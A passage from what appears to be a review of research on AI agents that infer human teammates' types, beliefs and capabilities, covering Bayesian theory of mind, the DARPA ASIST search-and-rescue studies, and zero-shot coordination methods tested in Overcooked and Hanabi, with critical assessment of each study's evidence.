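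Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, instead reweight the evidence over time, so that the AI quickly recognises a change of type. They tested the method on visitors to a public science exhibition, using hand-written types and assuming that people switch between a few simple behaviours. The visitors played repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. The program won significantly more often than the visitors at rock-paper-scissors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it influenced what people expected of it so that both sides ended up cooperating. This is good evidence that simple types can be useful against real people, but weaker evidence about whether the types described those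 people correctly. Neither game involves a shared job with different roles.

**The person may not fit any type on the list.** The AI can still become confident that they are one of those types, because Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another.

 

Suppose a partner is neither a cook nor a server but takes whichever item is nearer, and ends up taking ten onions and ten dishes. The AI will then assign a 99.98% probability to the partner being a server. It will keep giving dishes a 70% chance, although the partner takes them half the time. Its cross-entropy will be about 0.78 nats, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each item a 50% chance. Albrecht and colleagues therefore developed a statistical test that an agent can run during the interaction to check whether its types fit the partner's behaviour.

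Another option is to revise the model when it fails. In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025) use small decision trees, each of which predicts whether a teammate will take one particular action. The trees' inputs include the person's last two actions, what they are holding and whether it is a weekday. The first version needs only about 1,000 recorded examples, and the agent revises a tree when its predictions keep failing. A person could read such a tree and dispute it. The experiments took place in a simulated household.

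### Strategies learned from data

Hand-written types limit an AI to the behaviours its programmers thought of. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent called TALENTS that learns types from records of play instead.

The records came from games between trained programs. One neural network compresses 50 time steps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers, and another must predict the player's next 50 actions from those numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups similar players into strategies. These strategies are *latent*, meaning nobody defined or named them, so the AI may assign a partner to a cluster without anyone being able to say what the partner wants.

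During a game, each strategy predicts the partner's next action, and the agent shifts weight towards the strategies that predicted well. This is a cautious version of Bayes' rule in which each action counts for less. The agent then takes a fixed share of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all the strategies, so that none of them drops close to zero. In the example of the cook and the server, with ordinary Bayesian updates and a share of 10%, the probability of "cook" levels off at about 0.93 after twenty onions, and two dishes then bring it down to 0.23. Without the sharing step, it took twelve dishes to make "server" the more likely type. However, sharing the weight also prevents the AI from becoming quite certain of a partner who really is consistent.

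With simulated partners, the results depended on the kitchen layout. In an open layout, the best version of TALENTS scored 842 points, while two comparison agents that don't sort partners by strategy scored 574 and 470. In a layout that strictly divides the work between players, TALENTS scored 57 and the simpler comparison agent scored 79. The researchers also replaced the partner halfway through some games. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step didn't adapt to the new partner and scored lower in the second half.

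*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* then reports a study in which 119 people recruited online each played three four-minute games, one with TALENTS and one with each of two comparison agents. Although TALENTS was trained without human data, its teams scored significantly higher than those of both comparison agents. People also rated it as more trustworthy and easier to work with than the simpler comparison agent. But the study didn't check whether TALENTS correctly inferred the strategy each person was following. The agents were also trained differently, so the higher scores can't be attributed entirely to better inference.

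In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) infer the partner's intended next step, which is easier to interpret. Their system chooses from 44 possible steps, such as picking up an onion from the pile or delivering a dish. One network, trained on every kind of partner, predicts what the current partner intends. Other networks, each trained on a single group of similar partners, do the same. The agent finds the group whose network has most closely matched the general network's predictions, and switches to a policy that specialises in that group.

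All the partners in these experiments were programs. The agent matched or beat a single all-purpose agent in six of seven layouts when it could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when its view was limited. Ni and colleagues also checked how often each method chose the same action as an agent trained with that partner. Their method did so more often than every alternative except one that used a Bayesian update. The older Bayesian approach is evidently still competitive, at least for choosing the next move. The title uses "theory of mind" more narrowly than psychologists do, since the system predicts immediate intentions but doesn't attribute beliefs, true or false.

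### Estimating what a partner can do

A person who leaves a bulky box for a household robot to carry may prefer to do something else, or may be unable to lift it. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, try to infer what a partner is able to do, because this will still hold when the pair moves on to another task. They represent a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as chopping, handling tomatoes or delivering a dish.

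The probability of a whole sequence of actions under each possible list is hard to calculate, so the AI uses simulations instead. It draws 500 candidate lists, plans how the pair would have done the task if each were true, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If the partner can chop according to more than half of the remaining lists, the AI concludes that the partner can chop.

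The method worked very well with simulated partners in a tidying task, where the share of capabilities that the AI got wrong fell almost to zero within five tasks. In a version of Overcooked, it fell to between 0.18 and 0.20. The method was much less accurate with people. Fifteen participants played 15 games each with certain actions blocked, and the researchers later ran the method on the recordings. Its error was 0.49, 0.75 or 0.46, depending on which actions were blocked. People rarely did the job the way the planner would have, so the AI often rejected every candidate list of capabilities and learned nothing.

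An improved version compares each list with up to 50 different plans and keeps it if any of them is close enough. This reduced the three errors to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27, a large improvement on the first version. But for two of the three groups, the method did only slightly better than an AI that assumed participants could do everything. The game has ten capabilities, and the participants who couldn't handle vegetables lacked three of them, so that assumption would have given an error of 0.30, compared with the method's 0.29. Those who couldn't handle plates or make deliveries also lacked three, and the method's error for them was 0.27. The two approaches may make different mistakes, since assuming full ability misses every real limit, while the improved method may find some and invent others. Still, this is weak evidence that the method can tell what a person is able to do. The participants'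 limits were also artificial, whereas real skill comes in degrees and improves with practice.

Even with a correct list of what its partner can do, the AI wouldn't know what the partner will do next. In the Overcooked tests with simulated partners, the AI gave its partners far fewer jobs that they couldn't do, but two of the three kinds of partner still had to correct its choices about as often as before. There are several good ways to make the same dish, so the AI can know that a partner is able to chop without knowing whether they plan to.

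### Partners who want something else

Most of this work assumes that the partner shares the AI's goal, but *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) drops that assumption. In one of its two games, players collect apples, oranges and plums, and some fruit takes two players to pick. Each player gets points only for certain kinds. If the partner wants apples and the AI wants plums, the AI should leave the plums that need two players and pick only those it can pick alone.

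Inferring a partner's goals from behaviour helps an AI agent more when it has less direct information about those goals. In one study, researchers gave an agent a noisy cue about its partner's goals and compared two versions of it, one of which also learned to predict the partner's actions from what had happened so far. Learning to predict these actions raised the agent's average score by only 5.5% when the cue was fairly clear, but by 95.2% when the cue was much noisier and by 142.6% when there was no cue.

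These partners were all simulated, and the agent's internal model predicted their actions; any knowledge it had of their goals was implicit. In the other game, an agent can lose reward by assuming that everyone is a collaborator. Two players get the largest reward by meeting in a corner that rewards them both, while a tile in the centre gives a small reward to anyone who reaches it alone. When the players had no goal in common, and so no reason to meet, a standard learning agent chose the centre less than 30% of the time. The rest of the time, it usually went to a corner and waited for its partner.

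## Inferring what human team members believe

An AI cannot use a record of someone's habits to predict a mistake that comes from a false belief, such as the firefighter's return to the blocked stairwell. To predict that mistake, it has to work out what the firefighter could have seen, what they would have concluded from it, and which belief and goal best explain where they are going.

### From what someone sees to what they believe

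The standard method is *Bayesian theory of mind*. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented an early version, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) explains a fuller one with an example about food trucks. A hungry student leaves the office on a campus with two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this walk judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. A program built on the assumption that people want whatever they walk towards could not infer this, because no Mexican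 truck was there.

For a single action, the calculation is:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, S the situation, P what the person perceives and D what they want. B₀ is their belief before they looked, B₁ their belief afterwards, and B stands for both. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the AI works out the right-hand side for every possible explanation and then scales the results to add up to 1. In words, a good explanation has four properties:

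- someone with that belief and that goal would probably act this way
- they would have come to that belief from what they saw and what they believed before
- they could have seen it from where they were
- the explanation was plausible to begin with

The model assumes that people usually choose an efficient way to get what they want. Its answers closely matched those of human participants in two experiments with many such scenes, which is evidence about how people interpret one another's behavior. The experiments don't show that those interpretations are correct, because the student was a triangle moving around a grid and had no beliefs to check the answers against.

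Now take a rescuer called Red, who is searching a collapsed building with two teammates. They leave numbered markers outside the rooms. Red's instructions wrongly give marker 1 as "regular victim here", while both teammates' instructions give it as "no victim here". The AI knows that one of the three has the odd instructions but not which one. It also thinks that Red is probably looking for victims, but might be there to clear rubble. Red sees a teammate's marker 1 on a door and goes in. With invented probabilities, the AI would reason like this:

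| Red's goal | What Red thinks marker 1 means | Probability beforehand | Chance of going in | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat victims | No victim | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Treat victims | Victim | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Clear rubble | No victim | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Clear rubble | Victim | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.11 |

The most likely explanation is now that Red wants to treat victims and misreads the marker. Taking both possible goals into account, the probability that Red misreads the marker has risen from 0.33 to 0.56. If Red then takes out a medical kit, that probability rises to 0.67. If Red instead starts clearing rubble, it falls back to 0.33, because someone who came to clear rubble would have gone in regardless of what the marker meant.

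This assumes that Red saw the marker. Suppose there is only an even chance of that, and that a rescuer who misses the marker goes in with probability 0.5 if looking for victims and 0.6 if clearing rubble. The probability that Red misreads markers then rises only to 0.44. The AI therefore needs good information about what people have looked at as well as what they have done.

### Six AI systems and 64 rescue teams

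Red's problem comes from a real experiment. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). According to DARPA's *ASIST* page, the aim was to build AI that could infer the goals and knowledge of human partners, predict what they would need and act on it. The programme involved 320 people from 31 organisations, according to slides by its evaluators.

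*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 64 three-person teams. The players searched a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft while talking over a voice link. Each player could work as a searcher, who moves victims; an engineer, who clears rubble; or a medic. A medic could treat a regular victim alone in 7.5 seconds for 10 points. A critical victim was worth 50 points, but all three players had to gather to wake the victim before treatment could start. Every team played two 15-minute missions. Before the second mission, half the teams had three minutes to plan, while the others did maths problems.

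The researchers gave the players different knowledge. Each player's map showed victims and rubble in a part of the building that was blank on the other two maps. Two players received the same marker legend, but the third player's legend swapped the meanings of markers 1 and 2. Nobody told the players that the legends differed. This created a version of the Sally and Ann puzzle in which a real person holds the false belief and acts on it under time pressure.

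Six research groups built AI systems to interpret the missions. The groups at the University of Arizona, the University of Southern California and Charles River Analytics used probabilistic models. The company SIFT generated competing explanations of the players' actions, including what the players believed. A group from DOLL and MIT built a story of the team for each member, and Carnegie Mellon used neural networks. The systems worked from the game's records and were not members of the teams. The evaluators tested them on 24 missions that the developers could not train on. Human observers watched videos of the same missions that included the players' voices, positions and screens.

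| What to predict | How often | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The team's final score | Three times per mission | 0, where a perfect forecast scores 1 |
| Which map each player had | Three times per mission | 1 in 6 |
| Which marker legend each player had | Three times per mission | 1 in 3 |
| Whether the player with the odd legend would enter a room that a teammate had marked | At each such room | Accuracy of a random choice |

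The six AI systems nearly always did better than guessing, but the observers beat all of them on all four tasks. On average, the observers scored 0.47 above guessing and the AI systems 0.35. No system was consistently better than the others, so the study gives little reason to prefer one method over another.

Those averages probably overstate how well everyone inferred the players' beliefs. A program could score much better than zero on the first task by always forecasting the average team score, and better than random guessing on the last task by always predicting the more common outcome. Neither method uses any information about what the players believe.

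On the individual tasks, the AI systems came closest to the observers in predicting the team's score and working out who had which map. They were further behind in working out who had the odd marker legend and what that person would do as a result, so they were weakest, relative to people, at attributing false beliefs. They got better at identifying the legends as each mission went on and players laid more markers. Their score forecasts also improved, perhaps partly because the score had less time left to change.

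They did not reliably improve on the maps. Other researchers in the programme found that players often ignored their maps, which would have left few clues in their behaviour. This points to a weakness in the answer key, which recorded the information players received. If three players discuss their markers and discover the mix-up, none of them has a false belief any more, but the answer key stays the same. *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) took a more direct approach, with a dataset that records what pairs working together in Minecraft believed about the world and each other as they worked.

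### Why human observers became the yardstick

The ASIST researchers could grade every answer without observers because they had decided which legend each player received. But if an AI correctly identifies the odd legend half the time, it might be reasoning badly, or the players might have revealed little. Huang (2023) argues that people's performance on the same task is a reference point for what to expect. These people can also explain their reasoning, which may give developers ideas.

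Huang tested this with an earlier ASIST study of 57 people who each played three missions alone. Some had learned that a detector's beeps revealed which victims were in a room, and that yellow victims were worth more points than green ones. Some had learned only about the points, and the rest had learned neither. Three graduate students who knew the experiment well watched the recordings and inferred each player's training. They were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They also predicted which type of victim each player would rescue next with 67.3% accuracy.

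In this study, the three AI systems that attempted both tasks beat the observers. They identified the training with 64% to 80% accuracy and predicted the next rescue with 70% to 96% accuracy. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the developers reported their own systems' results and the observers couldn't replay the video. The observers could also hear players state their plans, which sometimes misled them. One player promised to save a yellow victim next, then came across a green one and saved that instead. Some players explained afterwards that a victim they passed by might be hard to find again.

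The observers therefore did worse than the AI systems in one study and better in the next. Hearing people talk may be more useful when three of them are coordinating, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. In any case, "as good as a human observer" has no fixed meaning, and a study that uses the phrase should also report how the observers compared with chance.

### Finding the player with the odd legend

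Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, built a system called ToMCAT to identify which player had the odd legend. Every second, it checks whether a victim is on a player's screen and whether the player has put down a marker. If a victim has just come into view, putting down a 2 fits the common legend and putting down a 1 fits the odd one. ToMCAT assumes that players notice every victim on their screens and keep the victim in mind for about five seconds on average. If a marker comes much later, ToMCAT is likely to treat it as a sign that there is no victim nearby.

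The players may also agree on one meaning, in which case the person with the odd legend will start using markers like everyone else. ToMCAT therefore estimates a legend for each player and another for the team. In one mission, player 1 put down a 2 near some victims, as the common legend requires. ToMCAT at first attributed this to a team agreement, and wrongly raised its estimate of how likely player 1 was to have the odd legend. As player 1 kept using the common legend and player 3 the odd one, ToMCAT correctly identified player 3 instead.

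Soares and colleagues used only each team's first mission. They tested ToMCAT on 52 of these missions, each time with a model trained on the others. It identified the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the game's records contain clues to a false belief and that a fairly simple model can find them.

The comparison with people is much weaker. On 12 further missions that human observers had also judged, ToMCAT scored 41% and the observers 33%. That is about five correct answers against four, and someone guessing at random would get at least five about 37% of the time. Soares and colleagues correctly call their results comparable to those of human observers, but these observers did no better than chance. The scoring was also strict on the observers, marking them wrong whenever all three named different players. They were more accurate than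 ToMCAT when they agreed with one another, but they agreed in only some of the missions.

Most of ToMCAT's mistakes came from missions in which players rarely used the markers or invented their own uses for them. One player placed a 2 marker wherever there was rubble to clear. Because ToMCAT's possible marker meanings did not include "rubble", it treated the lack of victims nearby as evidence for the odd legend.

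### Detecting that teammates disagree

A coach may be able to prevent accidents by recognizing that two people are working from different assumptions, without knowing exactly what everyone believes. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, look for such misalignment in simulated heart surgery. Their program considers each person separately and calculates how probable that person's actions would be under each possible belief. If two people's most likely beliefs differ, it reports a misalignment.

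In the first simulation, a surgeon asks a trainee anaesthetist for protamine, a drug that restores normal clotting after a bypass. The trainee should give it gradually, because giving it all at once can cause a dangerous reaction, but may believe that the full dose goes in at once. The researchers generated 300 operations, and in 155 of them the trainee held this mistaken belief. When the surgeon made the request, before any harm was possible, the program detected 119 of the 155 cases, a *recall* of 76.8%.

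Recall doesn't measure false alarms. The program was right in 66.3% of all operations, which implies that it raised an alarm in about 65 of the 145 where nothing was wrong. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when lives are at stake. That is reasonable for a single operation, but a team that hears a false alarm in nearly half of its normal operations may start to ignore the alarms.

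In the second simulation, one nurse asks another to fetch either sutures or a scalpel, and the program has to infer from their movements whether the request was understood. The program can detect that a request was made, but not which item was requested. It found 75.9% of the misunderstandings five steps after the request, and 98.5% once it had the complete record.

No people took part in either simulation. The researchers wrote the rules for each simulated person's behavior and gave the program the same rules. For example, simulated trainees who understood the procedure talked to the surgeon more, and the program used this to identify the others before they touched the drug. Real trainees may go quiet for other reasons. The results show that the calculation works when its assumptions are exactly right.

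Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, apply similar reasoning to messages between real people. They used records of 29 teams of five people who had five minutes to solve an imaginary art theft by text chat. For each question, such as who the culprit was, each person had one clue that the whole team shared and one of their own. Westby and Riedl then paired each person with a program that read the same messages and kept separate estimates of what that person and each teammate they could talk to believed about the culprit.

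When fitted to the data, the program named the same culprit as its human in 75.1% of cases. This is a modest improvement over the 66.2% that an AI would have scored if it knew the true culprit and assumed that everyone else did too. The program's accuracy was lowest, at 48%, for people who got the culprit wrong, which is where accuracy mattered most.

Modeling the teammates as well barely changed the hit rate, since a version that tracked only the person's own clues and messages still matched 73.0% of answers. But it made the program much better at judging how confident to be. Cross-entropy fell from about 1.0 nats to 0.74 with the teammates included, compared with 1.61 for guessing at random among five suspects. However, Westby and Riedl chose the full program's settings using the same answers, so it might do less well with new teams.

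The researchers also simulated, without sending any messages to people, what would happen if each program passed on the message that a teammate seemed to be missing. The programs' share of correct answers rose from 77.2% to 82.1%, compared with 79.0% when the messages were chosen at random.

Programmers can also write such models as explicit logical rules. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, implemented a framework for giving robots shared mental models. A robot might store the statement "the medic believes the north room is empty", along with others about the medic's goals, equipment and workload. With a simple rule that team members believe what they hear from one another, the robot could update its picture of the whole team after every remark. But that rule would fail with Red, who received the message and understood the opposite. Someone has to foresee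 such misreadings and write another rule to handle them.

### What the method needs in order to work

Someone also has to foresee which false beliefs a probabilistic model should include. ToMCAT's model specified in advance that exactly one player had a different legend, with two meanings swapped. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that people outside an experiment can misunderstand each other in ways nobody specified beforehand. A hospital could list some common mistakes, such as the wrong way to give protamine, but never all of them.

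The AI also needs a task model that accurately predicts what people would do under each belief. Seo and colleagues wrote their model by hand, and say that accurate rules for people's behaviour may be hard to obtain in practice. They were working on ways to learn these rules from data.

The biggest obstacle may be getting records of what people do and see. Minecraft can log every movement and every object that appears on a player's screen. An ordinary building site or hospital ward has no such log, and although cameras could supply part of it, footage of a nurse facing a monitor doesn't show whether the nurse read it. Westby and Riedl didn't need one because their teams communicated only by text, but people had to code the messages by hand, as "maybe yes" or "strong no" for each suspect.

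More recent work has removed some of these requirements. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) uses only transcripts of what team members say, with no game logs or model of the task. It sorts 222 missions from a later ASIST study into eight groups by the topics discussed. The average score ranged from 421 points in the worst group to 635 in the best. After reading a tenth of a transcript, the program correctly predicted the mission's group 47% of the time, compared with 15.8% for always choosing the largest group. Halfway through, it was right 90% of the time, but the group is determined from the whole transcript, including the half already read, which makes the prediction easier. Experience also explains some of the difference in scores, since the four best groups consisted mostly of teams on their second mission.

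TRIBE would be far easier to use in a real workplace than ToMCAT, but it doesn't infer what anyone believes. It might detect that Red's team talks like teams that score badly, but it couldn't identify Red as the one who misreads marker 1, so it couldn't determine which mistake to correct.

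## Training agents to work with people they have never met

Researchers can also train an agent with so many different partners or settings that it should be able to cope with anyone, instead of giving it a list of types or beliefs to choose from. The goal is *zero-shot coordination*, or working well with a new partner from the first encounter. Whatever the agent learns about people this way is an implicit model, which is harder to check.

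### Why self-play produces private conventions

Most of this work uses the Overcooked kitchen, where each cook can step in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Researchers usually test agents in the same five layouts. In one, Coordination Ring, the floor is a loop around a central counter. The cooks can work well if they both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they go opposite ways.

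Two copies of the same agent soon settle on one way of working together and stop exploring others. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In a cooperative game, neither copy gains by changing alone once the two have found something that works, whereas competitive players keep facing new situations because each keeps looking for ways to exploit the other. The cooperative agent therefore gets very good at one arbitrary convention and never meets a partner who follows a different one.

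Researchers can measure how poorly agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners without involving people. They train the same kind of agent several times from different random starting points, then pair agents from different runs, which is called *cross-play*. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten runs of self-play. In Coordination Ring, the agents cooked well with copies of themselves, averaging 287 points, but averaged only 41 with agents from other runs. In Forced Coordination, where one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots, the average fell from 200 to 10.

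The same problem occurs with human partners. When Carroll and colleagues paired self-play agents with people, the agents in Coordination Ring often kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only the top one, and it would wait for the person to serve soup from that pot while the person was filling the other.

### A partner cloned from human play

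Carroll and colleagues tried training the agent with a partner that behaves like a person. They recorded between 12 and 17 pairs of people in each kitchen and used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict what a player will do next in a given situation. A clone made from half of the recordings became the agent's training partner. A second clone, made from the other half, served as a *human proxy*, a program that stands in for a person in tests. The clones were crude and sometimes kept repeating a useless action, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same position.

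In the main test, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher than the self-play agent, and higher than one trained in a small group of agents that learned together. It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the other two kitchens.

This result is a little weaker than its influence on later work might suggest. The researchers left out 41 games, mostly because the person seemed to be testing the AI or getting in its way instead of cooking. This was reasonable, but with those games included, the lead over self-play just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06).

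The study also checked how well each program predicted what the participants did, which later studies of this kind have rarely done. Measured by cross-entropy, the clones predicted much better than the self-play agents, which were often confident and wrong. The self-play agents gave such low probabilities to some of the participants' actions that the researchers counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This limits the penalty for one mistake to 6.9 nats and improves the self-play agents' scores the most. In the two kitchens where the clone was a poor model of people, the agent trained with it also did less well. This suggests that training with a more accurate model produces a better teammate, but the study used only five kitchens, and the researchers offer the link as speculation.

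A clone also behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so it leads its partner into more situations. That variety might explain the benefit, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agents trained in a group had more variety and still did badly. But they conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They also suggested training one agent to work in any kitchen, which might force self-play to discover the conventions people use. Much of the later research has in effect tested these two ideas.

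### Other-play

Other-play, a method that uses no human data, comes from research on the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and give one another hints about colour or number so that the team can play its cards in the right order. Self-play agents reach superhuman scores partly by inventing codes that a person would have no way of knowing. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that means the partner should play the first card from the left, whatever its colour.

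Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use the fact that swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. During training, other-play in effect shuffles the colours for one of the partners, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. A code that depends on blue then fails, so the agents have to find conventions that still work when the colours are shuffled. The method assumes only that people have no reason to treat interchangeable things differently.

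Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) report in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that other-play improved results with human partners. The main limitation of other-play is that somebody has to tell the agent which things are interchangeable, and working this out automatically is computationally hard. It is easy to see that the colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, but a kitchen with pots and dishes in odd places may have no exact symmetry, even though moving around it clockwise or anticlockwise works.

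### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, assume that the important differences between people are in their conventions and their skill. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, first trains 32 self-play agents separately, so that they end up with different conventions. It saves three versions of each: one untrained, one that earns about half of the agent's final score, and one fully trained. A new agent then practises with all 96 versions, which no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

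Training with unskilled partners as well as skilled ones greatly improved the agent's results. With a human proxy, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the same restriction reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0, apparently because the agent had not learned to work with beginners.

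In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than self-play and also higher than an agent trained with a human clone. People also preferred it to the clone-trained agent, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). An agent seemed able to learn to work with people without any information about them.

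But the clone in this comparison was trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the training partner, about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had used. The comparison therefore shows that training with 96 simulated partners worked better than training with one poor imitation of a person. A more accurate imitation might have done better.

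### Generated partners

A group of 96 partners still contains only 32 conventions, and people may use others. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a network to generate new partners. One part of the network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaved, much as the TALENTS agent does with eight. Another part uses those numbers to predict the player's next action. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, perhaps with a style between those of two recorded players. The method, called GAMMA, assumes that real people will resemble some blend of the recorded players.

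The recordings can come from programs or people. When there are only a few human games, GAMMA can learn mainly from simulated players, then adjust the network with the human games and choose numbers close to those that describe people.

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens. One was Counter Circuit, a larger loop in which cooks can also pass onions across the middle counter. The other was a new version with tomatoes as well as onions, where adding the wrong ingredient can ruin the soup. The table gives the average scores of six of the agents in one-minute games.

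| What the agent trained with | Counter Circuit | Kitchen with tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play partners | 26 | 34 |
| Partners generated from fictitious co-play | 58 | 65 |
| A clone of human play | 54 | 85 |
| Partners generated from human play | 60 | 78 |
| Partners generated from a more varied simulated group | 81 | 88 |
| Partners generated from that group and adjusted to human play | 91 | 93 |

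The clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as fictitious co-play in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. This may be partly because the clones had more human data and this version of fictitious co-play used only eight self-play agents instead of 32. Strouse and colleagues had found that smaller groups do worse. Neither study shows whether human data is better than simulated data, because each gave one side an advantage.

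Generating partners usually helped, and adding human data gave the best results. But in the kitchen with tomatoes, the best agent's lead over the simple clone-trained agent was not statistically significant. Generated partners are also limited by the recordings they are generated from. One group of simulated players never learned to use tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't either, and agents trained with those partners scored only 35 points with people in that kitchen.

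### Training across many kitchens

All the Overcooked agents described so far trained in the same kitchen where they were tested. Jha and colleagues took up the other suggestion from 2019 and trained a single agent across many kitchens by self-play, with a copy of itself as its only partner. Their program can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ layouts by moving the pots, onions, dishes and serving points.

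This method assumes more about conventions than about people. The layout changes in every game, which makes a rule such as "go to the third square from the left" useless, so the agent has to learn habits that work anywhere, such as keeping out of its partner's way. Jha and colleagues expect people to share these habits.

In 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play scored zero, and so did E3T, a method that makes self-play partners act partly at random. The cross-environment agent could still cook and deliver soup with partners it had never met.

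Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent had never trained in these two kitchens, while fictitious co-play and E3T had. It scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. People collided with it least and rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than the other agents. The researchers think it may lose points because it goes along with whatever the person is doing, even if that is a bad plan.

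Varied kitchens and varied partners each seem to help, but combining them hurt performance when Jha and colleagues tried it. Adding E3T's random partner behaviour to cross-environment training lowered the average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2. The learning curves suggest that the agent was struggling to learn about a noisy partner and a new kitchen at the same time, and that it would need a larger network and longer training.

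### Cross-Environment Co-Play

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* made the combination work. The method is called Cross-Environment Co-Play, and it has two stages.

In the first stage, six agents learn separately by self-play across generated kitchens, exactly as in the 2025 study. As in fictitious co-play, the researchers save an early, a middle and a late version of each agent, for a total of 18 training partners.

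This stage is only worthwhile if agents trained in many kitchens still develop different conventions, and they do. The researchers compared the agents' choices in identical situations. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some of the agents carrying an onion tend to go up and start moving clockwise, while others go right and start moving anticlockwise. Such conventions lowered scores in a simpler game, in which two players must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, the 2025 method scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

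In the second stage, a new agent practises with the 18 partners, which no longer learn, in constantly changing kitchens. It also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Its network summarises everything it has seen so far in a memory and uses that memory both to choose actions and to make predictions. Training maximises:

expected score − λ × (average of −ln p(next state | memory, own action))

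The term in brackets is the cross-entropy of the agent's predictions, and λ sets its weight relative to the score. The agent already knows its own move, so much of what it has to work out is its partner's move. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, for example, the agent has to predict both that the partner will drop the onion in and that the pot will then contain one more. The prediction task therefore rewards the network for learning about its partner, without specifying what to learn. Without this task, the agent scored clearly lower in cross-play.

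The researchers recruited 73 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in random order. Four of the agents, including fictitious co-play, had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. The other two, the 2025 cross-environment agent and Cross-Environment Co-Play, had not trained there. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than all the others. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

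This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to work with strangers in an unfamiliar kitchen. It is weaker evidence that the method is the best available, because the six agents didn't include GAMMA, any agent trained on human data, or E3T, which had beaten the cross-environment agent in 2025.

It also isn't clear that a wider range of partners explains the success. In the researchers' measurements on the five standard kitchens, the training partners in Cross-Environment Co-Play were about as varied as those in fictitious co-play, and less varied than those in another method that it beat. The prediction task and the changing kitchens may matter more.

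### What the network learned about its partners

Each next-state prediction implies that the partner will move up, down, left or right, or stay put. These implied moves matched the partner's actual moves well above chance for simulated partners and above chance for the people in the study, although the agent had trained without any human data.

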